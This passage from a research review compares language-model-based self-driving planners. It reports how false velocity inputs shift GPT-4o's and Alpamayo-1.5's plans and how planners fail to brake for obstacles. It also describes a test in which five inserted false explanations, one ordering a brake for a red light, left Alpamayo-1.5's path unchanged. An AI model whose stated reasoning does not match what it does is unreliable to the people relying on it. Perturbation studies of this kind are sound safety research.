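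False motion data also changed the plans of GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model. When Song and colleagues gave it a false sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed, the endpoint of its plan moved 2.55 m on average, 1.35 times as far as the false velocity alone would have carried the car.

Cercola and colleagues tested two other planners. Senna's driving decision, which it outputs in words, was to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was an obstacle, although its output often mentioned the stopped vehicle. Changing the speed it received, however, changed how often it braked.

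VaVAM, which plans from video and has no ego-state input, ran into obstacles less often than Alpamayo-1.5 in single plans. In closed loop, it collided just as often and left the road in most drives. Removing the speed input is therefore not enough to make a planner respond safely to hazards. The two models differ in so many other ways that comparing them does not show how much the speed input contributes to Alpamayo-1.5's failures.

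*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking of vision and past motion in one test of Alpamayo-1.5, on a nuScenes scene in which the car accelerates through a green light. With the written explanation hidden, hiding the images as well changed the plan greatly, while hiding the past motion instead changed it only somewhat. This result carries less weight than the one Cercola and colleagues obtained from 240 recordings, because it comes from a single scene and the researchers judged the size of the changes from plots. But it suggests that the ranking can vary with the scene and with how researchers remove an input.

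The two studies agree about the explanations. When Chembu and colleagues inserted five false explanations, including an order to brake for a red light, Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. Across 13 models, they also found almost no correlation between how accurately a model answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately it planned paths.

The strongest evidence against a general failure is SimLingo's result on Bench2Drive. SimLingo is also built on a language model, and it had a driving score of 87.7 in the October 2026 re-run by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues. It was trained on CARLA driving in which an expert demonstrates how to respond to hazards, which suggests that the scarcity of emergency braking in ordinary recordings explains at least part of Alpamayo-1.5's behaviour. Training a version with more braking examples, or one without past motion, could have separated the two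 explanations, but Cercola and colleagues did neither.

Their results also may not apply to NVIDIA's newest planner, Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA released the weights of this 34-billion-parameter model in August 2026. *Instructions Before Actions*, a benchmark from November 2026, compares both Alpamayo models with a simple extrapolation of the car's speed and turning rate. However, it tests how planners respond to a passenger's instructions, not whether they brake for an obstacle.
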